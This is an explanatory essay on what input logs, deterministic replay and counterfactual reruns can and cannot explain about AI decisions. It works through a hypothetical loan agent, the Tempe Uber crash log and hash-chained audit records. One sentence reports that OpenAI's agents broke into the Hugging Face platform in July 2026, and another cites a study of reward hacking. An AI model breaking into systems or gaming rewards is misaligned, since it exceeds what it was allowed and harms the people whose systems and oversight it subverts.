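# What complete input logging and deterministic replay can and cannot explain about AI decisions

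## Recording, replaying and explaining a decision

Input logging means storing everything an AI system receives when it makes a decision: the user's request, the operator's standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, and the results that other programs send back. Deterministic replay means computing the decision again from that record to get the same output. Engineers have debugged ordinary software this way for more than twenty years. In 2026 several groups published recorders for AI systems, including *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which uses the aviation term "black-box recorder".

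When an AI system refuses someone a loan or deletes the wrong file, people want to know why. A complete record of the inputs and an exact rerun can reproduce the decision without explaining it. A bank could reproduce a loan refusal exactly and still be able to tell the applicant only that the same inputs give the same result every time.

In a hypothetical case, a bank decides loan applications with an AI agent, which is a language model that can call other programs, its tools. The agent reads an application, retrieves the applicant's credit file, calls an affordability calculator and declines the loan. The run's trajectory is the ordered sequence of its model calls, tool calls and results. The applicant asks why the loan was declined. The bank keeps an input log, which contains the application, the bank's instructions to the model, the credit file as it stood that morning and the calculator's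 result.

### What an output depends on

Language models read and write text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens. The model produces one token at a time. A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler then picks one token using those scores. The model adds that token to the text, and the network computes the next scores from the longer text.

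Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write this process as a pair of functions. The network's scores depend on the text so far and on the weights, the numbers that training fixed. The sampler's choice depends on the scores and on some random noise. With one more argument added, each call to the model has the form:

output = f(weights, input, random draws, serving stack)

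The serving stack is the hardware, numerical routines and scheduling software on which the model runs. It can affect the output, even though the arithmetic is supposed to be the same everywhere. According to the *Reproducibility* page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used serving program, results are reproducible only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, and only after users change the default settings. For an agent, the function applies once per model call, and each tool's result becomes part of the input to the next call.

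The random draws are the least familiar of the four arguments. Suppose the loan decision comes down to a single token, and the network gives "approve" a logit, or score, of 2.0 and "decline" a logit of 1.6. The softmax, the standard way to convert logits to probabilities, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The results before division are 7.39 for "approve" and 4.95 for "decline", so "approve" has a probability of about 60%.

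Before this conversion, the sampler divides every logit by a setting called the temperature, T. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary in which the most likely word has a probability of 44% at T = 1, 59% at T = 0.5 and 95% at T = 0.1. At T = 0, the sampler picks the option with the highest score, which the textbook calls greedy decoding.

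A sampler can draw from these probabilities in several ways. One of them separates the network's contribution cleanly from that of chance. For each token *i*, with logit ℓᵢ, the sampler draws a noise value gᵢ and picks the token with the largest

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise has to come from the Gumbel distribution, which can be sampled by drawing a number *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln *u*). The rule then selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, a result that Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, trace back to Gumbel's work of 1954. They built the rule into vLLM, where it shortened the time per token by up to 10% on the models they tested.

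In the loan case, let T = 1 and let the draws of *u* be 0.405 for "approve" and 0.666 for "decline". The noise values are then 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, and the agent declines even though the network scored approval higher. With the same noise it will decline every time, but with fresh noise it approves about six times in ten. At any temperature below 0.5, the same noise would have produced an approval. A log that held the application, the credit file and the calculator's figure but omitted the draws or the temperature would therefore not determine the decision.

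A sampler's random draws take little space to store. They come from a random number generator, and a starting number, the seed, fixes the whole series it produces. Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state at every token, which takes 16 integers in the PyTorch library. Saving the noise itself would take one value per vocabulary entry, over 150,000 for some current models. They also point out that a seed fixes the order of the draws but not which draw goes with which token, so a rerun that starts from the middle of an earlier reply gets the wrong draws.

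A seed may not be enough to reproduce the same output. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding, which needs no random draws, always gives the same string for the same context and model. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of commercial model services vary even at temperature 0, because of numerical effects in the serving stack. OpenAI lets developers set a seed, provides a "fingerprint" that identifies its current system configuration, and promises outputs that are "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft warns its customers that replies can still differ when the seed and the fingerprint both match.

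### Record and replay in ordinary software

The method comes from debugging. Some faults appear once in a thousand runs, when two events coincide, and disappear when a programmer looks for them. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003) used recording and replay to debug an industrial robot controller, and added the recording instruments to a military aircraft radar.

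The best-documented modern tool is rr, a recorder for Linux programs that began at Mozilla. Its design, described in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), relies on the fact that processors are mostly deterministic, so the same instructions run on the same memory give the same result. A recorder therefore doesn't need to store each step. It stores everything that enters the program from outside, along with the few things inside it that could differ between runs, and later recomputes the rest.

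rr records at the boundary between the program and the operating system. When the program reads a file, rr saves the data the operating system returns. During replay, rr copies the saved data into memory instead of opening the file. The timing of interruptions also varies from run to run, so rr runs one thread at a time and records where each switch between threads occurred, mainly by counting the conditional branches the processor has executed. On the workloads that mattered most to Mozilla, recording and replay each took less than twice as long as a normal run.

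Replay regenerates the contents of the program's memory at every moment, with few exceptions, so a developer can stop it anywhere and inspect a value that nobody thought to record. This is the strongest argument for replay over plain logging, but it holds only if the recomputation is exact.

Most large models run on graphics processors, which can write to memory they share with a program, outside the recorder's control. O'Callahan and colleagues dealt with this by switching off direct access to the graphics processor, so rr would be unable to recompute a large model running in the usual way. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, moves the boundary, as most agent recorders do, so that the model falls outside it along with the file system and the clock. The agent's ordinary code stays inside, and each reply from the model is recorded as an input.

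### Playback is not deterministic replay

Moving the boundary changes what a rerun can show, but the rerun may be called a "replay" either way. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, offers "deterministic replay" of any agent run. The agent's code runs again, but each model call returns the stored reply instead of running the model. Nakajima is open about this and does not claim that running the agent is reproducible. A better name for this is playback, which means showing or feeding back recorded outputs without computing them again. Deterministic replay would run the logged application and credit file through the same weights, with the same random draws on the same serving stack, and compute "decline" again.

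The meaning of "replay" also varies elsewhere. NovaFabric has five replay modes, three of which run nothing. One of these three, called "exact", produces a report on whether the stored run has a fixed software environment and a seed on every call. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses "replay" to mean repeating an execution under stated conditions, with live or frozen tools, and then comparing it with the record. *NovaFabric* treats a second call to a hosted model as "a new experiment, not a reproduction", because providers change their models without notice.

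Playback requires much less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for its guarantee, none of which requires the model to be deterministic. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed. The agent's own code must behave deterministically. The log must capture every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state. The software must return a stored result only after checking that the request and its position in the sequence match.

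It also proves less. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, recorded six small agents doing something harmful, such as refunding an amount equal to the order number. Full playback reproduced each run identically twenty times without calling a model, but the tests used fixed stand-ins for models, so the result shows little more than that the replay machinery works. When Chawla and Koul fed back every recorded output, their test failed the faulty code, the repaired code and a harmless rewording in all six cases, because playback returned the tool's stored output regardless of any change to its code. When they replayed only the steps before the tool call and ran the tool live, the test failed the faulty code and passed the other two versions every time.

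The same holds for the model. If the bank plays back its log, the word "decline" appears because it is in the log, and it would appear even if the bank had since replaced the model. Playback can show that the bank's own software passed the right credit file to the model and acted correctly on the reply. Only deterministic replay can show that the recorded inputs were sufficient to produce that reply. Whether the bank can do this depends a good deal on who runs the model. Shah observed that a local model serving one request at a time, with a fixed seed, replays exactly. A bank that rents its model from a provider has neither the weights nor the serving stack, so it can only play back the log or send the request to the model again.

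### When two runs count as the same

A claim to have reproduced a decision also needs a standard for what counts as a match. At least five such standards are in use or implied, and they vary widely in strictness.

| Level | What matches in the loan case | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent declines again | It may have skipped the calculator |
| Tools used | It calls for the credit file and the calculator again | The order and the number of calls |
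| Tool order | It makes the calls in the same sequence | Whose file it retrieved, what came back, the decision |
| Tokens | The model writes the same text throughout | The logits behind each token |
| Bits | Every logit agrees to the last binary digit | Running time and other outward circumstances |

Some levels imply others. The same order of tools implies the same set of tools, and the same bits with the same draws imply the same tokens. But neither the same decision nor the same tool use implies the other, and Khatchadourian's data include examples of both mismatches. He analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two synthetic financial tasks. On the task of sorting out faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases. It used the same set of tools in all three on 56%, and the same tools in the same order on 26%. In one case, a trade with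 a negative price, the label was "quarantine" each time, but only one of the three runs called for a human to look at it. On the other task, a different model used the same tools in the same order across runs in three cases but reached different decisions.

The 84% may make the agent look slightly better than it is. When Khatchadourian's software found no valid label in an answer, it filled in a default, which for this task was "quarantine", and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from real choices. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely with more reruns. A system that gives one answer 90% of the time will be unanimous over three runs 73% of the time, but over eight runs only 43% of the time. For the loan agent, which has a 60% chance of approving, three runs with fresh noise would all agree about 28% of the time.

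How closely a replay must match the original run depends on its purpose. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) consider controlled processes such as regulated software development, and ask which differences between runs survive into later steps rather than whether the outputs are identical. By that test, a loan applicant mainly needs the decision to match. An investigator who wants to use a rerun as evidence that the log is complete has reason to ask for matching tokens or bits, because with only two possible decisions, a matching decision could be a coincidence.

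### Four questions in one "why"

The applicant who asks why may want any of four things. The simplest is an account of what happened, for example that the agent retrieved a file, the calculator returned a figure, and the model wrote "decline". An investigator can get this from a reliable log without rerunning anything.

She may want to know what made the difference. Answering that means comparing the actual run with one that did not happen, in which her income was higher or the credit file lacked an old default. This requires a counterfactual rerun, which is a replay with one thing deliberately changed. In the example, one factor that made a difference is already known, because with different noise she would probably have got the loan. Exact replay doesn't reveal this, since it repeats the noise along with everything else. Other factors may have mattered equally, such as a calculator figure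 that pulled the two logits close together, so the question can have several true answers. Shah separates it from the question of what happened because the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the action was decided on.

Or she may be asking what mechanism in the model turned her credit file into 2.0 and 1.6. Replay repeats all of the arithmetic in between, but someone still has to interpret it.

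Finally, she may be asking whether the refusal was justified. That depends on the bank's lending rules, the law and whether the credit file was accurate, and a perfect rerun has no bearing on any of them. As Khatchadourian notes, a system that gives the same wrong answer every time has perfect agreement across runs. *NovaFabric* lists four good questions that follow every incident, but they don't cover whether the agent was right. The questions are what the agent did, whether the record can be trusted, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce it later, and what changed and with what effect.

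People who disagree about the value of logging and replay tend to have different members of this set in mind, and they hold four views. The first is that a complete, trustworthy record makes an AI system accountable, because it lets outsiders establish what the system received and did. The second is that the record is valuable mainly as a starting point for experiments, in which someone changes an input or a step and sees whether the outcome changes. The third, which opposes both, is that nobody has explained a decision until they can describe the computation inside the model that produced it. The fourth is that accountability is a matter of rules, reasons and responsible people, so the bank owes the applicant a justification that a person will take responsibility for, however well its engineers can rerun the model.

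## The view that a complete record makes AI systems accountable

The idea that a complete record makes an AI system accountable comes from aviation. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the system's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, so it was essential for establishing responsibility.

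Their case is easiest to appreciate when there is no record. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an elderly woman living with a care robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor and the robot wandering about. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the accident and why it didn't raise the alarm. They depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill for an answer, and the manufacturer may not know either. Winfield is quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* as saying that without an internal log, "It'll be more or less impossible to tell what happened".

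Any explanation of an AI decision has to start from an account of what happened, and a record can show that a machine worked properly as well as that it failed. Some supporters claim that a record can also explain why a machine failed. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a recorder would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The recorder would store the successive states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its ethical reasoning. The claim is plausible for a governor that follows rules written by its designers, because a person can read each recorded state as a step in its reasoning. It is much less obvious for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

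### What the draft standard records

Winfield's group built and tested several recorders on small robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's operation. The recorder holds three kinds of record. Each begins with its size, date and time and ends with a checksum, a short number used to detect accidental damage to the data.

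| Record | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data (one record) | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of a responsible person; recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
| Data data (one record) | Number of robot records stored; where the next one goes; dates and times of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
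| Robot data (as many as fit) | Time on the robot's own clock | Motor commands and actual motor positions; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following and temperature sensors; gyroscope and accelerometer; sound clips; camera frames; text commands and replies; decision code and reason; WiFi status; manufacturer's own fields |

The decision field comes closest to an explanation. It holds a four-digit code for the robot's next action and, if the manufacturer chooses, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The same record includes readings from eight infrared sensors, six of them at 0.05 and two neighbouring ones at 0.23 and 0.15. An investigator can compare the stated reason with what the robot sensed.

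The standard guarantees little of this. Everything about what the robot sensed, did or decided is optional, so a record containing only times, a size and a checksum would comply. The manufacturer or operator chooses what the decision codes mean. When the memory fills up, new records overwrite the oldest. The suggested recording intervals are two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and ten seconds or more for camera images, so the record only samples the robot's inputs and can't be used for deterministic replay. The standard's designers wanted to give investigators evidence and didn't intend the record for replay.

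In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield called version 0.1 of the standard incomplete because it specified only the data and their format. He invited comments and promised further versions. His project later presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a roundtable with a UK parliamentary group on data analytics. The University of Oxford's notice of the event still directs readers to the 2022 paper.

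### Why flight recorders explain crashes

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 quantities, including the positions of the control surfaces, the pilots' control inputs and the autopilot's settings. These quantities are informative because engineers know the physics that connects them. An engineer can use the airspeed, the weight and the angle of the elevator (the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose) to calculate how the aircraft should have moved, then compare that with how it did move. A mismatch points to something the recorder didn't measure, such as ice on the wings.

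Recorders also work because trained investigators have to use them. The first national agency for investigating air accidents was set up in 1915, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a country to investigate when a foreign aircraft has a fatal accident on its territory. Investigators combine the recorder's data with company documents and interviews with pilots and maintenance engineers. They try to establish what happened, why, and how to keep it from happening again. Jirotka, writing for the Bavarian research institute bidt, says a black box improves safety only as part of such an investigation.

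Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out that air accident investigators work separately from anyone who assigns blame. Under European rules, nobody may use information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which encourages staff to speak openly. This separation fits badly with the aim of accountability. Winfield and Jirotka want a recorder that helps to establish responsibility, but a company that expects its log to be used against it has a reason to log less.

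Governments could create most of the institutions for AI. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues knew of no established process for investigating accidents with social robots. Outsiders have since looked into particular AI incidents, as the evaluation group METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU's AI Act requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk, but such a requirement doesn't by itself provide anyone with the skill and authority to read them.

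The physics is harder to replace. In the loan case, an investigator has no independent theory for calculating what the model should have done with that credit file. Only the model itself can be used to predict its output in detail. A mismatch with aerodynamics can show that something went wrong along the way, but rerunning the model can only confirm that the inputs lead to "decline".

### A log that did explain: the Tempe crash

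On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and Uber gave it the driving system's recorded data. These are the main entries on how the system labelled the pedestrian and where it expected her to go.

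| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
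| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The table alone does not explain why the system tracked a person crossing the road for more than five seconds and repeatedly treated her as stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, gives the design rules that do. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the system ignored the object's past positions, so each change discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road.

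Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure the person's movement.

Other rules explain the last 1.2 seconds. The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force too abruptly. In an emergency it delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

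A reader can check part of this with basic physics. At the recorded 43.2 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop. The recorded speeds put the point of impact about 22 metres ahead, so the system could no longer have stopped in time within its own limits.

Other recordings contradicted the operator. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the driving system. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Records from streaming services showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds until one second before the crash.

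Investigators could explain the car's behaviour from the log because its entries had human meanings, such as "bicycle" and "static", and because Uber, which had a representative in the group investigating the automation, could document the rules that led from one entry to the next. The log had no readable states between the laser measurements and the labels, so it shows that the measurements produced "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle", but not why they never produced "pedestrian". In one passage the NTSB attributes this to the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. In another it says that the system could generally identify pedestrians, and that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Neither passage explains how the system got from the laser measurements to a label.

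Most of what a language model does is like that unexplained step. The bank's log can show the credit file as input and "decline" as output, with logits of 2.0 and 1.6 if someone kept them, but it has no entry like "label changed, so past positions ignored".

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The newer software differed in several ways, so the test did not isolate the effect of any one change.

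The NTSB relied on much more than the driving log to assign responsibility. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Much of the evidence came from interviews and company records, which showed, for instance, that Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash and that its managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars.

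### Auditable agents

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) update the argument for agents that send emails, make payments and delegate work to one another. They claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and who or what was responsible, and auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so.

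With those definitions the claim is close to a truism, since nobody can determine compliance without evidence. It also says only that a record is necessary, not that it is sufficient. The useful part of the paper is its account of what the record must contain, which it divides into five dimensions.

Action recoverability requires enough detail to reconstruct each action that matters. If the bank's log shows that the agent called the affordability calculator but omits the figures it sent, the call can't be reconstructed. Lifecycle coverage extends this requirement to retries, blocked attempts and human approvals. If the loan agent first tried to approve the loan, was stopped by an automatic check and then declined it, a log showing only the decline would be misleading. Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain from the user through any other agents to the tool that acted.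 Evidence integrity requires that the record be protected against later tampering.

The remaining dimension is policy checkability. An auditor who tests a rule against a log may find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. Suppose the bank requires a person to approve every refusal that is based on an old default. If its log format has no field for human approval, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether anyone followed the rule. Someone designing a log should therefore start with the rules that an auditor will want to check and include the fields needed to check them.

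This works only for rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues leave out rules that need judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. They also record actions that matter for policy rather than every internal state of the model. An agent could do well on all five dimensions while nobody understood why its model chose "decline".

Nian and colleagues draw their evidence from three sets of tests. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues present these security flaws only as indirect evidence that such systems would be hard to audit.

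The second, more direct test used Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy and writes a protected record of each. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the second or more that a model typically takes to respond, so delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. Aegis did not capture the full chain of delegation behind a call.

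The last test covered cases where logs are missing. The researchers hid a statistical signal in the text each agent generated, then used it to identify which of four to six agents had written each part of a joint output. They attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was only 21% to 24% accurate, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested.

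Nian and colleagues built all the tools they tested and acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of any deployed system. Their evidence includes nothing comparable to the Tempe investigation, in which outsiders used the log from a real failure to reach a verdict.

### What a hash chain proves

A record is of little use in a dispute if its owner can secretly edit it. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection: none, a log that accepts only additions, a hash-chained log and a digitally signed one. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, called its hash. With a good function, such as the SHA-256 that Aegis uses, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

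Suppose the bank's log has three entries.

1. Credit file retrieved.
2. Calculator result: applicant can afford £310 a month.
3. Decision: decline.

The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Later, an employee changes £310 to £210 to make the refusal look better. When an auditor recomputes the chain, h₂ no longer matches the stored value. If the employee replaces h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to h₃.

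The employee can also replace h₃, since anyone can compute the hashes. If the bank controls the whole file, it can rewrite the chain from the altered entry onwards and leave no mismatch. The chain protects against this only if someone else holds a copy of h₃, for example a regulator who receives the latest hash every night. With that copy, the regulator can detect any change to the three entries, including the removal of the last one. A digital signature also lets outsiders check the log, but if the bank holds the signing key, it can sign a rewritten log too. The checksum in the 2022 robot standard is weaker than all of these. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic function, which guards against accidental corruption but not deliberate edits.

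Even a perfectly protected chain shows only that nobody has altered an entry since the program hashed it, not that the entry was true. If the calculator returned £410 and a fault in the bank's software wrote £310 into the log, every later check will succeed. The checks will also succeed if the software never logged something at all.

Checking whether a log entry was true requires a second source. In the Tempe case, the log came from the company under investigation, so the NTSB compared it with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders and found that the two agreed on the car's movements. Those recorders held no data on how Uber's software had labelled the pedestrian, so the investigators had to rely on Uber's data for the labels. The bank's investigator could ask the credit bureau for its copy of the file it sent that morning, but no outside party has a copy of what passed between the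 calculator and the model.

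## The view that replay matters because the input can be changed

An auditor with a complete and trustworthy log of the loan decision still doesn't know whether the applicant's postcode affected it. She can find out by changing the postcode and running the model again. On the second view, this is the main reason to keep an input log. An exact replay matters because it gives the auditor an unchanged run to compare with the changed one.

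*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that such experiments let people examine algorithms in ways they cannot examine each other. A court that suspects discrimination in hiring has to establish how a manager chose between candidates. The manager may lie, and even an honest manager may not know, because people often construct their reasons after they have chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can work out what a screening algorithm will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can rerun it on a rejected candidate with one characteristic changed and see whether the decision changes.

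They add the condition that the law must make firms store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. An input log alone doesn't meet this condition. A bank that rents its model can store every application, but it can experiment only for as long as the provider keeps the same model running. A rerun can show that the postcode mattered, but finding out why the model came to depend on postcodes requires examining the data and the goal its developers used in training.

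Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this kind of experiment into an explanation for the person affected. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and that it would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. These explanations don't require describing the inside of the model, which they think would mean little to most applicants. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such information can help meet the legal duty to explain an automated decision.

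Reading the log is a poor substitute for changing an input and rerunning the agent, at least for agents that search in several steps. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted single documents that an agent had read and reran the rest of its search. The effect of deleting a document had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how useful that document looked on its own.

### The same noise or fresh noise

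The two-salary example assumes a system that always gives the same answer to the same application. A language model usually draws its answer at random, which makes "would have" ambiguous.

In the loan case, the network gave "approve" a logit of 2.0 and "decline" 1.6. The noise added 0.1 and 0.9, so "decline" won by 2.5 to 2.1. Suppose a different postcode raises the logit for "approve" to 2.6 and changes nothing else. If the auditor reruns the decision with the same noise, "approve" wins by 2.7 to 2.5. If she reruns it many times with fresh noise, the approval rate rises from 60% to 73%.

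The same-noise rerun shows that this refusal depended on the postcode, while the fresh-noise reruns show how the agent tends to treat applications like hers. Either finding can hold without the other. If the noise for "decline" had been 1.2, its total would have been 2.8 and the agent would have refused her even with the new postcode, but the approval rate would still have risen by 13 percentage points. An applicant who wants to know whether she lost a loan because of her address therefore needs the same-noise rerun, while a regulator who suspects bias against a neighbourhood needs the approval rates from the fresh-noise reruns.

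If the agent approves the changed application in a single run with fresh noise, that does not show that the new postcode made the difference, because the agent would also have approved the original application six times in ten.

Reusing random draws, which statisticians call using common random numbers, greatly reduces the number of runs an experiment needs. With fresh noise, the auditor needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 60% and 73%. If both versions in each pair of runs use the same noise, about 13 pairs in 100 will change from "decline" to "approve" and none will change the other way. She needs only 22 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, and if the replay is exact, the postcode must have caused it.

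Outsiders usually cannot do this, because providers don't give them the random noise used in sampling. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro through their public interfaces, so it had to estimate the effect of a model's actions by sampling again.

Someone who has the model but not the noise can partly reconstruct the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from the token the model chose. It draws a plausible winning total for that token and lower totals for all the others, then subtracts the logits to get noise that would have produced the same choice. Many sets of noise fit any choice, so the method gives only a probability that a different input would have changed the outcome. Out of 100 runs on the original application, about 40 decline, and the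 new postcode would turn about 13 of those into approvals. If the bank stored the noise, it can tell the applicant that the postcode made the difference; otherwise it can tell her only that there is about a one in three chance that it did.

### Why the probabilities do not settle it

The one-in-three figure assumes that the sampler adds Gumbel noise. Other common samplers give the same figure when there are only two options, but they can give completely different figures when there are three.

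Suppose the agent can also refer an application to a member of staff. For one applicant, the probabilities of "approve", "refer" and "decline" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the agent refers her. She asks what would have happened if she had requested a larger loan, for which the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The sampler gives each option a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, draws one number uniformly at random from that range, and picks the option whose stretch contains the number. The answer to her question therefore depends on the order of the stretches.

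| Order of the options | Draws that gave "refer" | Result of the same draws for the larger loan |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, refer, decline | 0.5 to 0.7 | Decline, which now covers 0.5 to 1 |
| Refer, approve, decline | 0 to 0.2 | Refer, which still covers 0 to 0.2 |

With the first order, the agent would have declined every applicant it referred, but with "refer" listed first, it would have referred them all again. The two samplers' probabilities match exactly both before and after the change, so no number of reruns with fresh noise can distinguish them.

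Gumbel noise gives a third answer. To be chosen both times, "refer" has to beat each rival option at the higher of that rival's two probabilities, which is 0.5 for both rivals. This happens in one sixth of all runs, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/6. The agent refers one fifth of all applicants like her, so five in six of those it refers would be referred again and one in six would be declined.

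Oberst and Sontag (2019) demonstrated the problem with a similar example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to know whether particular hospital patients would have lived under a different treatment policy. With the options reordered, a change in policy could switch the outcome to an option that the change had made less likely, even though the original outcome was as likely as before. To exclude this, they proposed a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an outcome may switch to another option only if that option's probability grew by a larger factor than the original's.

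They proved that Gumbel noise satisfies this condition, but acknowledged that no data could show that patients' outcomes arise that way. The condition doesn't settle the loan case either. The probability of "decline" grew by a factor of 5/3 while that of "refer" stayed the same, so the condition allows a switch from "refer" to "decline", and all three samplers satisfy it. Chatzi and colleagues, who use Gumbel noise to regenerate text, cite later work by Haugh and Singal showing that the condition can allow some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

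The problem is smaller for a language model than for a patient, because the sampler is software. The bank's engineers can look up how it works and record its version in the log. The same-noise question then has a definite answer, but the answer may be unsatisfying. An applicant who hears that a larger request would have meant a refusal could fairly object if this is true only because "refer" comes after "approve" in a list of tokens. Approval rates don't depend on that order, which is a reason to report them alongside any same-noise result.

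### Reusing noise in longer texts

A loan decision can come down to one token, but most replies have hundreds, and each token affects the ones after it. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few tokens. With the same noise, it followed the original almost until the captain finds the island she was looking for. Lyra then loses everything, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 altered replies, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original on average than fresh noise did.

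The altered ending shows that the name affected the story, but not that the model associates "Maeve" with happy endings. Once one word differs, the later noise applies to a different text. An experimenter would need to compare many stories with and without the name to find out whether it tends to produce happier endings.

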